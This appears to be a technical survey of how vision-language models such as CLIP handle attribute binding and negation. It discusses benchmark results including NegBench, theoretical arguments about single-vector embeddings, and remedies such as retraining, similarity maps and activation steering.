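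They then trained their own dual encoders on artificial scenes, represented as lists of features instead of pictures, and tested them only on unseen objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to bind reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000 objects, the largest test, raising the share from 30% to 40% took accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect. Formulas that included products of features predicted these models' embeddings well, while formulas that only added features failed on whole objects. Across about 500 models, those that generalised better also fitted the product formula better. Models trained on rendered pictures gave similar results, but none of these experiments used natural photographs and captions.

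Ordinary captions probably provide much less practice at matching colours to objects. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model* cites a 2024 study by Schrodi and colleagues, according to which models favour objects over attributes because captions mention objects more often. The caption "a car and a bicycle" contains no information about colours, and "a red car" names no second object that could be red instead. Song and colleagues also cite work that links the weakness to the captions used in pretraining. The experiments on artificial scenes support this explanation only indirectly, because they varied how many combinations a model was trained on but did not test the style of real captions.

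Even a well-trained encoder has to fit the whole scene into one vector. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much gets lost. Each of their pictures contained 18 objects, drawn from 64 possible combinations of colour and shape. The share of binding information in a representation $Z$ is

$$\beta=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)}$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about which of the 64 objects are present and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has $Z$. For DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, the single summary vector contained 48.5% of the information, while the patch vectors together contained 92.2%. A linear probe could extract only 14.3% from the summary vector, but a probe that also multiplied pairs of components extracted 44.9%. This again points to products.

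CLIP's figures come from a related test with seven colours and seven shapes, in which Huang and colleagues first excluded the information that could be obtained from a list of the features alone. CLIP's summary vector, combined with the average of its patch vectors, contained 47.7% of the remaining information, or 56.4% in a version of CLIP that takes larger images. The near-perfect probe results on two-object scenes are therefore weak evidence of how CLIP handles crowded ones.

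### Is a single vector doomed to fail?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the problem is deeper than training. They set out four conditions that an ideal embedding space would meet, with cosine similarity as the score:

1. *Description.* A picture of a car is closer to "car" than to "ball", and a picture of both is closer to "car" than to some third object. Pictures of the same object in different colours are closer to each other than to pictures of something else.
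2. *Binding.* A picture of a red car is closer to "red" than a picture of a black car is. A red car with a black ball does not get the same vector as a black car with a red ball.
3. *Spatial relations.* Moving or rearranging the objects changes the vector, and pictures that share a position or an arrangement are closer than pictures that don't.
4. *Negation.* "No car" is further from "car", and from pictures of cars, than other captions are. "No car" and "no ball" are closer to each other than "car" and "ball" are, because many pictures fit both.

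They claim to prove that a space that meets the first condition cannot meet any of the others. The proof for binding has three steps. In it, $i(x)$ is the vector of a picture of object $x$, and $t(a)$ is the vector of the word for attribute $a$.

First, they place the picture of two objects where it is most similar to both objects and least similar to all the rest:

$$i(x^1,x^2)=\arg\max_v\Big[v\cdot i(x^1)+v\cdot i(x^2)-\sum_{j\ge3}v\cdot i(x^j)\Big]$$

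If the object vectors spread out evenly, they add up to roughly zero, and the best $v$ points along $i(x^1)+i(x^2)$. Second, a colour may only shift an object's vector slightly, because a red car must stay close to other cars, and the shift should go towards the word for the colour. So they set $i(x_a)=(1-\delta)\,i(x)+p\,t(a)$, with $\delta$ small. Third, they choose objects and colours with no special connection, such as cars, balls, red and black, so that "red" shifts both objects by the same amount $p$ and "black" shifts both by the same amount $q$. Adding the two objects gives

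$$i(x_a,y_b)\propto(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)\propto i(x_b,y_a)$$

This is the opening example again, for pictures instead of captions.

The proof's weak point is that it puts every vector at the exact optimum of a particular formula, while the conditions only require some similarities to be larger than others. A small departure from the optimum is enough to make the conclusion fail. Let $m$ be the direction that the two scenes share and $w$ a direction perpendicular to every other vector. Give the picture and caption of the red car and black ball the vector $0.99m+0.14w$, and give those of the swapped scene $0.99m-0.14w$. A picture then scores 1.00 with its own caption and 0.96 with the swapped one. Its similarity to "car" drops by only 1%, so the description condition still holds.

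Kang and colleagues added random noise to the colour shift and found that the two scenes still had a cosine of approximately 1. But their binding condition only requires a cosine below 1. Unlike random noise, training can also produce a consistent difference that both encoders share. A separate direction for every swap would soon use up the dimensions, but Uselis and colleagues' models handled 125,000 objects in 512 dimensions. Uselis and colleagues present their results as evidence against the supposed conflict between recognising features and recognising objects.

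CLIP's learned text vectors are not exact sums either. Feature sums leave 16% of their variation unexplained, and the probes could recover every colour in a two-object caption. The matrix $A$, which re-projects CLIP's embeddings, corrected most of the colour errors on CLEVR, although Kang and colleagues concluded that re-projection could not repair the embeddings. When they fine-tuned CLIP or trained a new scorer on its single vectors, performance stayed near chance, but they were testing spatial relations. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model* reports that the matrix also improved results on a spatial test when its training included spatial examples.

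The other two proofs have the same gap. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues take three pictures of the same two objects, where the first shares its position with the second and its arrangement with the third. In their proof, each picture's vector shifts towards the captions that are true of it and away from those that are false. Every caption is true of either the second or the third picture, but not both, so their shifts are exact opposites and the first cannot be close to both. Separate dimensions for position and arrangement avoid this. For example, with shifts of (1, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), the first picture has a dot product of 0.5 with each of the others.

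For negation, the optimum places "no chair" directly opposite "chair". With $M$ evenly spread objects, the cosine between "no chair" and "no penguin" is $-1/(M-1)$, and the cosine between "no chair" and "penguin" is $+1/(M-1)$. The two negated captions should be the more similar pair, because many pictures contain neither object. Adding a component shared by all negated captions would correct this, and some attempts to repair negation look for such a direction.

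So the argument explains why a model that only adds would fail, and CLIP is fairly close to such a model. But the argument does not show that every single-vector model must fail.

### Comparing every word with every patch

Kang and colleagues' remedy is useful even if the proof falls short. They keep CLIP frozen and compute the cosine between every caption token and every image patch. This gives a table with 30 rows and 197 columns, which they call a dense cosine similarity map. The table preserves the order of the words in its rows and the positions of the patches in its columns. A small convolutional network then turns it into a score.

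Words such as "above" and "not" have no matching patch, so their rows are mostly noise. The researchers replaced each of these rows with a fixed random pattern for that word, which the network can learn to recognise. They trained the network on about 20,000 examples.

| Accuracy (%) | CLEVR-bind (colours) | ARO attribution | What's Up (positions) | NegBench, COCO (negation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
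| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20.2 | 61.8 | 30.5 | 41.5 |
| NegCLIP | 21.8 | 72.4 | 33.2 | 31.4 |
| CLIP with similarity maps | 39.9 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 48.6 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The largest gain is on positions, and much of it depends on the special rows. In a version trained on synthetic scenes, removing them cut the What's Up score from 62.6% to 48.6%. The method therefore relies on a hand-written list of relational words. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini extend the list and simplify the captions, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped objects rose only from 60.2% to 63.8%. The version in the table also got worse at naming flowers, with accuracy falling from 67.7% to 43.7%.

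The training matters as well as the map. Song and colleagues tried averaging or maximising word-by-patch cosines without training, and every variant scored below ordinary CLIP on SugarCrepe. They explain that a high cosine only means that some patch matches the word, and two words can match the same patch. Zhang and colleagues found a related fault, in which the word "red" in "a yellow cylinder and a red cube" can match the patches of the cylinder. Their method, ABE-CLIP, corrects the word vectors before comparing them with the patches. It measures how the word "red" shifts the vectors of objects similar to a cube, adds the average shift to the vector for "cube", and subtracts the corresponding shift for "yellow".

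### Binding errors in generative VLMs

Several generative VLMs had trouble with binding in 2024, even though such models receive the patch vectors, which in DINOv2 contained nearly all the binding information. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tasks from the psychology of attention. Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern of errors is still informative.

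In the easy task, the models had to say whether a green circle was present among red circles. All four were always right, however many circles there were. In the hard task, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose towards 50.

People show a similar pattern when they have to answer quickly. Given time, they check objects one after another, but under time pressure they make more mistakes as objects are added. They sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle, an error psychologists call an illusory conjunction. Campbell and colleagues took the human results from earlier studies rather than giving people the same search task, so we can compare the patterns but not the scores.

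They also tested whether the errors come from shared features or just from the number of objects. In a scene with a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, the first two share a colour and the last two share a shape, so a model that mixes up features could report a yellow X. The researchers counted such triplets in scenes of 8 to 15 objects and asked the models to list what they saw. Errors increased with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. When the researchers showed pairs of objects in separate images instead of one, GPT-4V's accuracy at listing all the features rose from 85% to 100%.

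Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models reuse the same representation of "green" for every green object, which helps them generalise but causes interference when several objects appear together. They therefore expect that fine-tuning on scenes with many objects would reduce errors but weaken generalisation. Uselis and colleagues trained dual encoders that learned to bind and also handled new combinations, which casts some doubt on this trade-off, though their scenes contained at most two objects.

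Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied the internal workings of generative VLMs and found that they bind features by position. The model gives each object a kind of spatial index that does not depend on what the object is, and uses it to keep the object's features together. Binding errors could be traced to failures of these indices.

If position holds an object's features together, marking positions in the image might help. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each image, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan them in order. The table gives results before and after these changes. The search score combines accuracy on images that contain the target and images that don't, so a model that always answers "no" gets 0. For descriptions, lower is better.

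| | Search, flat shapes | Spatial questions, photographs (%) | Description errors, flat shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 → 0.73 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 1.94 → 1.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 → 0.66 | 37.4 → 46.2 | 3.01 → 2.20 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 → 0.02 | 58.7 → 66.8 | 3.65 → 4.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.30 → 0.40 | 80.1 → 77.0 | 8.12 → 7.39 |

The lines helped most in cluttered, two-dimensional scenes. In rendered three-dimensional scenes, GPT-4o's search score was already 0.91 and rose only to 0.93, and its descriptions got very slightly worse. Llama 4's descriptions got worse in both kinds of scene.

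On all four of the study's tasks, GPT-4o did worse when asked to think step by step about an unmarked picture than when the lines were drawn on it. Asking it to treat an unmarked picture as four rows also produced worse descriptions than drawing the lines.

It is less clear that the lines work by improving binding. Vertical lines gave GPT-4o a slightly better search score than horizontal ones, 0.76 against 0.73, but made its descriptions worse than no lines at all. Removing the row numbers barely affected search, but counting accuracy fell from 31.6% to 19.1%, close to the 16.9% that GPT-4o scored on unmarked pictures. For counting, at least, the numbered rows may mainly help the model keep track of its place. Izadi and colleagues also added instructions specific to some tasks, so the lines may not account for all of the improvement.

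## Searching for images of one thing without another: NegBench

In 2025 Alhamoud and colleagues published NegBench, a set of tests that measures how well vision-language models handle requests for one thing without another, such as "a beach with no people". Most of the models they tested were dual encoders, the usual choice for search. Several groups have since retrained CLIP on captions with negation, and by 2026 critics were asking how much the retrieval score depends on handling negation.

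### Building the test

Each item needs an object that is missing from the picture but could plausibly have been there, such as a fork at a dinner table. COCO and VOC2007, two collections of everyday photographs, list the objects in each picture, so the researchers counted how often objects appear together and chose a missing object that usually accompanies the ones shown. Where a dataset had no such lists, the language model Llama 3.1 proposed the objects and an object detector checked the pictures for them. The researchers used templates to turn the results into captions, which Llama paraphrased to vary the wording.

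NegBench uses the captions in two tasks. In the retrieval task, the model has to find the picture that matches an ordinary caption with a denial added, such as "There is no fork in the image". For COCO, the collection holds 5,000 pictures. In the multiple-choice task, the model has to choose the right caption for a picture from four options. The right caption may be affirmative ("This image includes A"), negated ("This image does not include B") or hybrid ("This image includes A but not B"). The wrong captions describe something absent as present, or something present as absent.

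NegBench has about 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, videos, chest X-rays and pictures made by an image generator. Most items appear in this total twice, once in the template's wording and once paraphrased. About half the examples use the generated pictures, which come in pairs that differ by one object, such as an armadillo with and without a cactus.

### Scores below chance

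When captions for COCO photographs also said that an object was absent, recall at 5 fell by 6.8 to 7.7 points for three versions of CLIP trained on different data. The generated image pairs were harder because each correct image has a nearly identical counterpart that contains the object the caption says is absent. On these pairs, recall fell by 23.0 points for NegCLIP, the version of CLIP trained on hard negatives, and by 18.0 points for ConCLIP, a version trained specifically on negation.

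The multiple-choice results were worse. The best score on COCO was 39%, from the original CLIP, and most models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy also depended heavily on the type of answer. On VOC2007, CLIP scored 82% when the right answer was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. Pokhrel and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 and got 82.6% for affirmative answers, 3.3% for negated ones and 59.0% for hybrid ones.

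The 3% is below chance because, as noted earlier, CLIP tends to pick the caption whose objects match the picture, even if the caption denies them. In one VOC2007 question, the picture contains a motorbike but no person, and the four options amount to:

- no person (correct)
- a person but no motorbike
- a person
- no motorbike

If a model ignores "no" and "not", the options become "person", "person, motorbike", "person" and "motorbike". The last fits the picture best, so the model picks the caption that negates the motorbike. Alhamoud and colleagues report that most CLIP-type models choose negated captions too often because of this affirmation bias, treating them as affirmations of objects that are in the picture.

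Ignoring negation can't fully explain CLIP's results, though. In a COCO example, the right answer says a person is present but a fork isn't, and one wrong answer is "No person is present in this image." A model that ignored negation would prefer the wrong answer because it doesn't mention the absent fork. Yet CLIP scores 59.0% on VOC2007's hybrid answers, more than twice the chance level. Negation words may have some effect on its scores, or the object named first in the caption may count for more.

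Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions of CLIP with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters and found that larger encoders did no better. Two newer dual encoders, SigLIP and AIMV2, also failed to beat the older models. Larger and newer encoders were still no better in October 2026. In *Know-Thy-Not*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested nine dual encoders, which scored between 23.9% and 31.5% on the COCO questions. So400m, the largest of the three SigLIP 2 encoders in the study, scored lowest.

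LLaVA, a generative VLM, did much better than the CLIP models on the same questions, even though it uses a CLIP image encoder. The image features therefore contain enough information to answer many of the questions. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that LLaVA's language model helps because it was trained on ordinary text, where negation is common.

### Chest X-rays

In *Study shows vision-language models can't handle queries with negation words*, Zewe gives the example of a radiologist whose patient has swollen tissue but a heart of normal size. If she searches for similar cases and the model returns patients with enlarged hearts, she may wrongly suspect a cardiac cause.

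Alhamoud and colleagues tested medical models on X-rays from the CheXpert collection. In the control task, models chose whether an X-ray showed lung opacity or atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue. In the negation task, they chose whether it showed lung opacity or did not. Accuracy was 15.8 percentage points lower on the negation task for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points lower for CONCH. These drops may not be due to negation alone, because telling two conditions apart is a different visual task from detecting one. CONCH's developers also built it for pathology rather than X-rays.

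Later studies found similar errors in models made for X-rays. In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) used CheXagent to search for X-rays without pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and often got X-rays with it. They then fine-tuned the model on pairs of opposite prompts and pictures. Accuracy rose by nearly 15% on negated and mixed prompts and fell slightly on positive ones, but the test used only 70 pictures.

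*CXR-ContraBench* (2026) describes a close parallel to the motorbike question. Medical VLMs could often pick out a finding such as consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) when no option was negated. When the options included "no consolidation", several strong models chose it for X-rays that clearly showed consolidation. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors but did not reliably prevent them. *NAST* (2026) reports that medical models do better with affirmative wording than with negated wording of the same meaning.

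### What happens to the text embeddings

Alhamoud and colleagues wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated captions for each of several objects, embedded them all, and plotted the vectors using principal component analysis, which projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most. With CLIP and NegCLIP, the captions for "X" and "not X" overlapped. With a Sentence Transformer, a model trained on text alone, the same captions separated by object along one direction and by affirmation or negation along another. The Sentence Transformer also placed "flowers but not cats" on the line between "flowers" and "not cats". The plot can hide differences in other directions, so the overlap doesn't prove that CLIP's vectors contain no trace of the negation.

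ConCLIP had a different fault. It separated negated captions from affirmative ones, but clustered the negated captions for all objects around a single point, so "no dog" and "no car" got nearly the same vector. Hybrid captions landed in the same region. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* gives an example of the resulting search errors, in which ConCLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge".

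This collapse is surprising because *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) reports that ConCLIP scored 99.7% on CC-Neg, a negation test made by ConCLIP's own developers, against 65.7% for CLIP. But every negated caption in CC-Neg denies something that is in the picture, so the negated caption is the wrong answer. A model can pass by giving a low score to any caption that contains a negation word, and ConCLIP does score negated queries lower than all others. Xu also used NegRefCOCOg, in which the model must choose which of two pictures a negated caption correctly describes. ConCLIP scored 55.2% on this test, slightly below CLIP's 57.7% and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

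Kim and colleagues explain the collapse by how often words occur in the training data. The word "without" can appear in thousands of negated captions, while any particular object is the denied one in only a few. If the text encoder roughly adds up its words, the result is

$$g(\text{“A without B”})\approx e_A+n+\varepsilon_B$$

where $g$ is the text encoder, $e_A$ is the vector for the affirmed object, $n$ is a shift shared by all negated captions, and $\varepsilon_B$ is a small term that depends on the denied object. The model learns $n$ well and $\varepsilon_B$ hardly at all, so it can recognise that a caption denies something without recording what. This accounts for "no dog" and "no car" getting the same vector. It doesn't explain the toilet, because the formula keeps $e_A$, and a search for a kitchen without a fridge should still find kitchens.

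### Retraining on captions with negation

Captions on the web seldom mention what is absent, so Alhamoud and colleagues tried to fix CLIP by training it on captions that do. They started from CC12M, about 10 million captioned pictures from the web. As when building the test, they used Llama to list objects that were present and objects that were plausibly absent, a detector to check them, and Llama again to write new captions. This produced two datasets. CC12M-NegCap has three captions per picture, each including a true statement that something is absent. CC12M-NegMCQ has four captions per picture, one true and three false.

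The first dataset works with CLIP's usual loss, which compares each picture with the captions of other pictures in the batch. For the second, the researchers added a multiple-choice loss, which compares a picture only with its own four captions:

$$\ell^{\text{MCQ}}_i=-\log\frac{e^{s_{i,c}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{s_{i,j}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the cosine similarity between picture $i$ and its $j$-th caption, $c$ is the number of the true caption, and $\tau$ is the temperature. All four captions mention similar objects, so the model can get a low loss only by learning what each one affirms and denies. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two:

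$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MCQ}}$$

As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on CC12M's original captions. The table gives the COCO results in per cent.

| Model | Extra training | Recall at 5, ordinary captions | Recall at 5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 54.8 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP | original captions | 58.8 | 54.5 | 34.7 |
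| CLIP | NegCap | 58.5 | 57.8 | 47.3 |
| CLIP | NegCap and NegMCQ | 54.2 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| NegCLIP | none | 68.7 | 64.4 | 28.6 |
| NegCLIP | original captions | 70.2 | 66.0 | 28.9 |
| NegCLIP | NegCap | 68.6 | 67.5 | 40.4 |
| NegCLIP | NegCap and NegMCQ | 69.0 | 67.0 | 56.2 |

In the study, CLIP's retrieval score on negated captions rose from 48.0% to 57.8%. But extra training on the original captions alone raised it to 54.5%, so about two-thirds of the gain had nothing to do with negation. Such training can't explain the multiple-choice gains, because it lowered CLIP's score on that test and barely changed NegCLIP's.

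The multiple-choice loss also reduced recall, much more for CLIP than for NegCLIP. Reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.99 raised CLIP's multiple-choice score from 47.3% to 54.4% but lowered its recall on ordinary captions from 58.5% to 54.2%, slightly below where it had started. On videos, CLIP's recall on negated captions was 43.9% after training with the combined loss, compared with 45.8% before any retraining.

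Pokhrel and colleagues report that retraining raised CLIP's score on COCO questions with a negated answer from 6.8% to 33.2%, and NegCLIP's from 13.9% to 25.9%. Retraining therefore removed most of the systematic error but left both models near the level of guessing. NegCLIP's overall gain came mainly from questions with hybrid answers, where its score rose from 16.3% to 60.1%, and affirmative answers, where it rose from 49.2% to 81.0%. Some of the improvement may reflect practice with the format, since the training questions closely resemble the test.

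### Two methods from 2026

Alhamoud told Zewe that the team had only rewritten captions and that they "haven't even touched how these models work". Two later methods changed the loss as well as the captions.

*HANCLIP* (Le, Durrant and colleagues, 2026) needs only 20,000 training examples. Each has a picture, its caption, a false caption, and a version of the true caption with negation words that don't change its meaning, such as "There is no doubt that" at the beginning. One part of the loss moves the vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space where distances grow rapidly towards the edge, and keeps the false captions away from the true ones. The other part uses angles to make the two true captions lie in nearly the same direction from the false one.

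For CLIP ViT-B/32, recall at 5 on negated captions rose from 47.9% to 56.0%. Retrieval with ordinary captions improved too, so part of the gain may again come from extra training. The multiple-choice score hardly changed, moving from 39.4% to 39.6%. The score on negated answers rose from 6.9% to 10.9%, while the score on affirmative ones fell from 69.2% to 62.4%. The training captions may explain the small gain on negated answers. The true captions with negation words all affirm what is in the picture, so the model gets little or no practice with truthful statements of absence.

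Le and colleagues say that hybrid answers improve more than negated ones because the affirmed object gives the model something to compare with the picture. That fits NegCLIP, which gained 12.4 points on hybrid answers and 0.7 on negated ones, but not the original CLIP, which improved at least as much on negated answers as on hybrid ones at all three model sizes.

Xu's Omni-NegCLIP does include truthful denials. One loss pushes an image away from captions that deny something it shows, and another pulls it towards captions that correctly say something is absent. A third term separates each ordinary caption from its truthful negated version, since the two might otherwise get almost the same vector. Xu trained only the first six of the text encoder's twelve layers, after finding that early layers learned negation better than later ones.

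Omni-NegCLIP scored 99.6% on CC-Neg and 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg. Without the loss that pulls pictures towards captions that correctly say what is absent, the NegRefCOCOg score fell to 54.8%, so those captions matter. Even the full model's 64.6% is modest, because guessing gives 50%. NegationCLIP, an earlier retrained model, scored 63.9% on the same test, three items fewer out of 440. Xu did not test Omni-NegCLIP on NegBench, so it can't be compared directly with HANCLIP.

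### Finding the scene and obeying the "no"

*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* raises two objections to NegBench's retrieval score. First, each caption has only one picture labelled as correct. Many COCO photographs fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight", but all except one count as errors. Second, recall depends on both finding the objects in the caption and handling the negation, so it rises when a model gets better at finding kitchens, even if the model still ignores "no person".

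The researchers therefore had a generative VLM, Qwen3-VL, judge the retrieved pictures. A language model first turns each query into two yes-or-no questions, so the judge doesn't have to interpret a negated caption. The first is whether the picture shows the scene described. If it does, the second is whether the picture contains the object the query excludes. A picture passes if the first answer is yes and the second is no. The table shows the percentage of queries for which each model's first result passed, using the largest judge. CLIP-CC12M is the CLIP that Alhamoud and colleagues retrained on negated captions.

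| | Is the labelled picture | Shows the right scene | Shows the right scene without the denied object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24 | 47.2 | 40.3 |
| ConCLIP | 26 | 47.2 | 41.6 |
| CLIP-CC12M | 28 | 49.9 | 43.8 |
| NegCLIP | 37 | 62.0 | 53.1 |

The judge accepted 40.3% of CLIP's first results, but only 24% were correct according to the labels, so unlabelled matches greatly affect measured accuracy. By the judge's standard, the two models trained on negation beat CLIP by only 1.3 and 3.5 points, while NegCLIP beat it by 12.8. The researchers attribute NegCLIP's gain to its more varied training data, which also covered attributes and spatial relations.

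Dividing the last column by the one before it shows how often the denied object was absent when a model found the right scene. The figure was 86% for NegCLIP, 85% for CLIP and 88% for the two models trained on negation. NegCLIP's lead therefore comes from finding the right scene more often. Its training on COCO captions probably helped, since NegBench's retrieval captions for these photographs are COCO captions with a denial added.

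CLIP can largely ignore the word "no" and still avoid the denied object 85% of the time because, as Kim and colleagues point out, few pictures in an ordinary collection contain both the wanted object and the denied one. They built a harder test, COCO-Confusion, in which every picture contains the wanted object and some also contain the denied one. For "a car is present but no traffic light", the model has to rank pictures of cars without traffic lights above pictures of cars with them. The score, mean average precision, reaches 100% when every correct picture ranks above all the incorrect ones.

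On the version with one wanted and one excluded object, all nine unmodified encoders scored between 61.1% and 63.2%. NegCLIP scored 64.4%, so its advantage almost disappeared. CLIP-CC12M reached 68.8% and NegationCLIP 72.9%, so training on negation seems to help when the test depends on it.

Short queries gave a similar result. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem* includes a test of 900 queries on 25,000 pictures, each query with at most two objects, actions or attributes and one negation. The first result passed both questions 53.1% of the time for CLIP-CC12M, 46.0% for NegCLIP, 44.9% for CLIP and 30.7% for ConCLIP. On a set of only ten queries for unusual generated pictures, such as books not made of paper, CLIP was right on six, and CLIP-CC12M and NegCLIP were each right on five.

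Kim and colleagues argue that contrastive training can't solve the problem completely. In their simplified model, each concept has its own direction, and a picture's component in that direction is positive if the picture contains the concept and zero if it doesn't. Suppose two pictures of a cat are identical except that one also contains a dog. For the query "a cat without a dog", the difference between their scores is

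$$s(\text{cat})-s(\text{cat and dog})=-\alpha_{\text{dog}}\,\beta_{\text{dog}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{dog}}$ is the dog component of the second picture and $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ is the dog component of the query. Since $\alpha_{\text{dog}}$ is positive, the right picture wins only if $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ is negative. But training pulls the query towards pictures of cats without dogs, whose dog component is zero. The closest match to those pictures has $\beta_{\text{dog}}=0$, which means that the model ignores dogs without penalising them.

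This covers only half of the contrastive loss. The other half pushes the query away from the rest of the batch, and any pictures of dogs there would push $\beta_{\text{dog}}$ below zero. In ordinary batches this effect is probably weak, because most of the dog pictures contain no cat and already score low. Pictures with both animals would strengthen it. Kim and colleagues reply that training on hard negatives produces a collapse like ConCLIP's, but their argument relies on their additive formula, which only partly explains that collapse. Still, the results so far don't contradict their conclusion. Removing the denied concept's direction from the query's vector, with no retraining, scored 73.2% on COCO-Confusion, and none of the retrained models they tested did better.

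## Repairing negation without retraining the model

Retraining CLIP on negated captions can take millions of examples and can lower its scores on ordinary queries. Several groups have instead kept the model frozen and changed the activations inside its text encoder, the query's embedding, or the image-text match score. A program can switch these repairs off when a query contains no negation, so results for ordinary queries don't change.

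### Where the text encoder registers "no"

CLIP's text encoder responds to negation words. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) gave CLIP photographs with pairs of captions such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes". It chose the right caption 68.6% of the time, where chance is 50%. For the items that CLIP clearly got right, they ran the plain caption through the encoder again, replacing one activation, at a single layer and word position, with the matching one from the negated caption. If the caption's match score with the photograph moved towards that of the negated caption, that activation carried the negation. In the first few layers, the effect appeared almost only at the position of "no". At layer 4 it shifted to the last two positions, and in the final layers to the last position, from which CLIP reads the caption's embedding.

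Sammani and colleagues built on this result in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026). They had a language model negate 4,000 COCO captions in varied wording, then recorded the encoder's activation at the last position for each caption and its negation. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the original captions from the negated ones. The layer 4 classifier was at least 99% accurate on held-out captions for all three sizes of CLIP they tried.

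That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an encoder that recorded only which words occur would still record "no" or "without". A classifier could detect those words even if the encoding held no information about what the caption denies.

A classifier can detect negation almost perfectly from a model that gets 6.8% on questions with a negated answer, because the classifier can pick out the one direction in which the captions differ. The model's answers depend on the match score, which adds up every direction, and the objects dominate the total.

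*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measures how negation changes the final embeddings of a dual encoder. Subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" leaves a difference about 31% as long as a full embedding. This difference is similar across objects, with an average cosine of 0.62, and it matches images without the object better (+0.008 on average) than images with it (−0.017).

If these figures are on the same scale as the match score, they are too small to matter. Suppose "a toaster" scores 0.26 with a kitchen that has a toaster and 0.15 with a kitchen that has none (invented numbers). Then "not a toaster" scores

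- with the toaster: 0.26 − 0.017 = 0.243
- without it: 0.15 + 0.008 = 0.158

The wrong kitchen still wins easily. The shift would have to be more than four times as large to reverse the order.

### Steering

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Sammani and colleagues take the classifier's weights at each layer, scale them to length 1 and call the result the negation direction, $w$. When a query contains a negation, they replace the activation $h$ at the last position with

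$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,w$$

at every layer of the text encoder. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.13. If $h$ has length 10 and is perpendicular to $w$, the new activation has 8.7 units along the old direction and 1.3 along $w$, a turn of about 8.5 degrees. With much larger values, accuracy fell, presumably because the content of the caption got lost.

They tested steering on the 900 short queries from the previous section, which they call SimpleNeg, such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". A generative VLM again judged the results. The table gives the percentage of queries whose first result passed, according to judges of three sizes, and the percentage for which at least one of the first five results passed.

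| | First result, 32B judge | First result, 8B judge | First result, 4B judge | Any of first five, 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 44.9 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 84.7 |
| CLIP retrained on 12 million examples | 53.1 | 55.9 | 55.0 | 88.0 |
| CLIP with steering | 54.3 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 98.0 |

On the first result, steering beats retraining according to the largest judge but loses according to the other two. With 900 queries, differences this small could be chance, so the two methods perform about equally well. That is still impressive for steering, whose classifier was trained on 4,000 captions and no images. On the first five results, steering's lead is larger and holds for all three judges. The researchers appear to have chosen $\alpha$ by its accuracy on these same queries, which would inflate steering's scores. They also leave longer queries, with several interacting objects, to future work.

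It is unclear how steering works. The direction is the same for every query, so it contains no information about the particular objects in a caption. Kim and colleagues point out that a shift common to all negated captions penalises the denied object no more than any object the caption doesn't mention. Steering may avoid this problem because it acts inside the encoder, where later layers still combine the altered activation with the words of the caption. Sammani and colleagues did not test this.

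### Scoring the denied object by its presence

Pokhrel and colleagues rely on what CLIP does well, which is matching things that are there. Their method, Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring, turns a negated caption into affirmative questions:

1. A text network with about two million parameters finds the negated phrase and the object it denies.
2. If the caption also affirms something, the method deletes the negated phrase and matches the rest. "A kitchen with no toaster" becomes "a kitchen".
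3. The method then asks CLIP how strongly the picture matches the denied object, and counts a strong match against the caption.

For a caption that only denies something, such as "no toaster", nothing remains after the deletion. The method then takes the score for the toaster's presence, $e$, and reflects it around a reference value $c$:

$$R=2c-e$$

The reference is the score at which the object is as likely to be present as absent. The researchers estimated it from web images, with an object detector supplying the labels. Take $c=0.20$ and the two kitchens from above:

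- with the toaster: $R=0.40-0.26=0.14$
- without it: $R=0.40-0.15=0.25$

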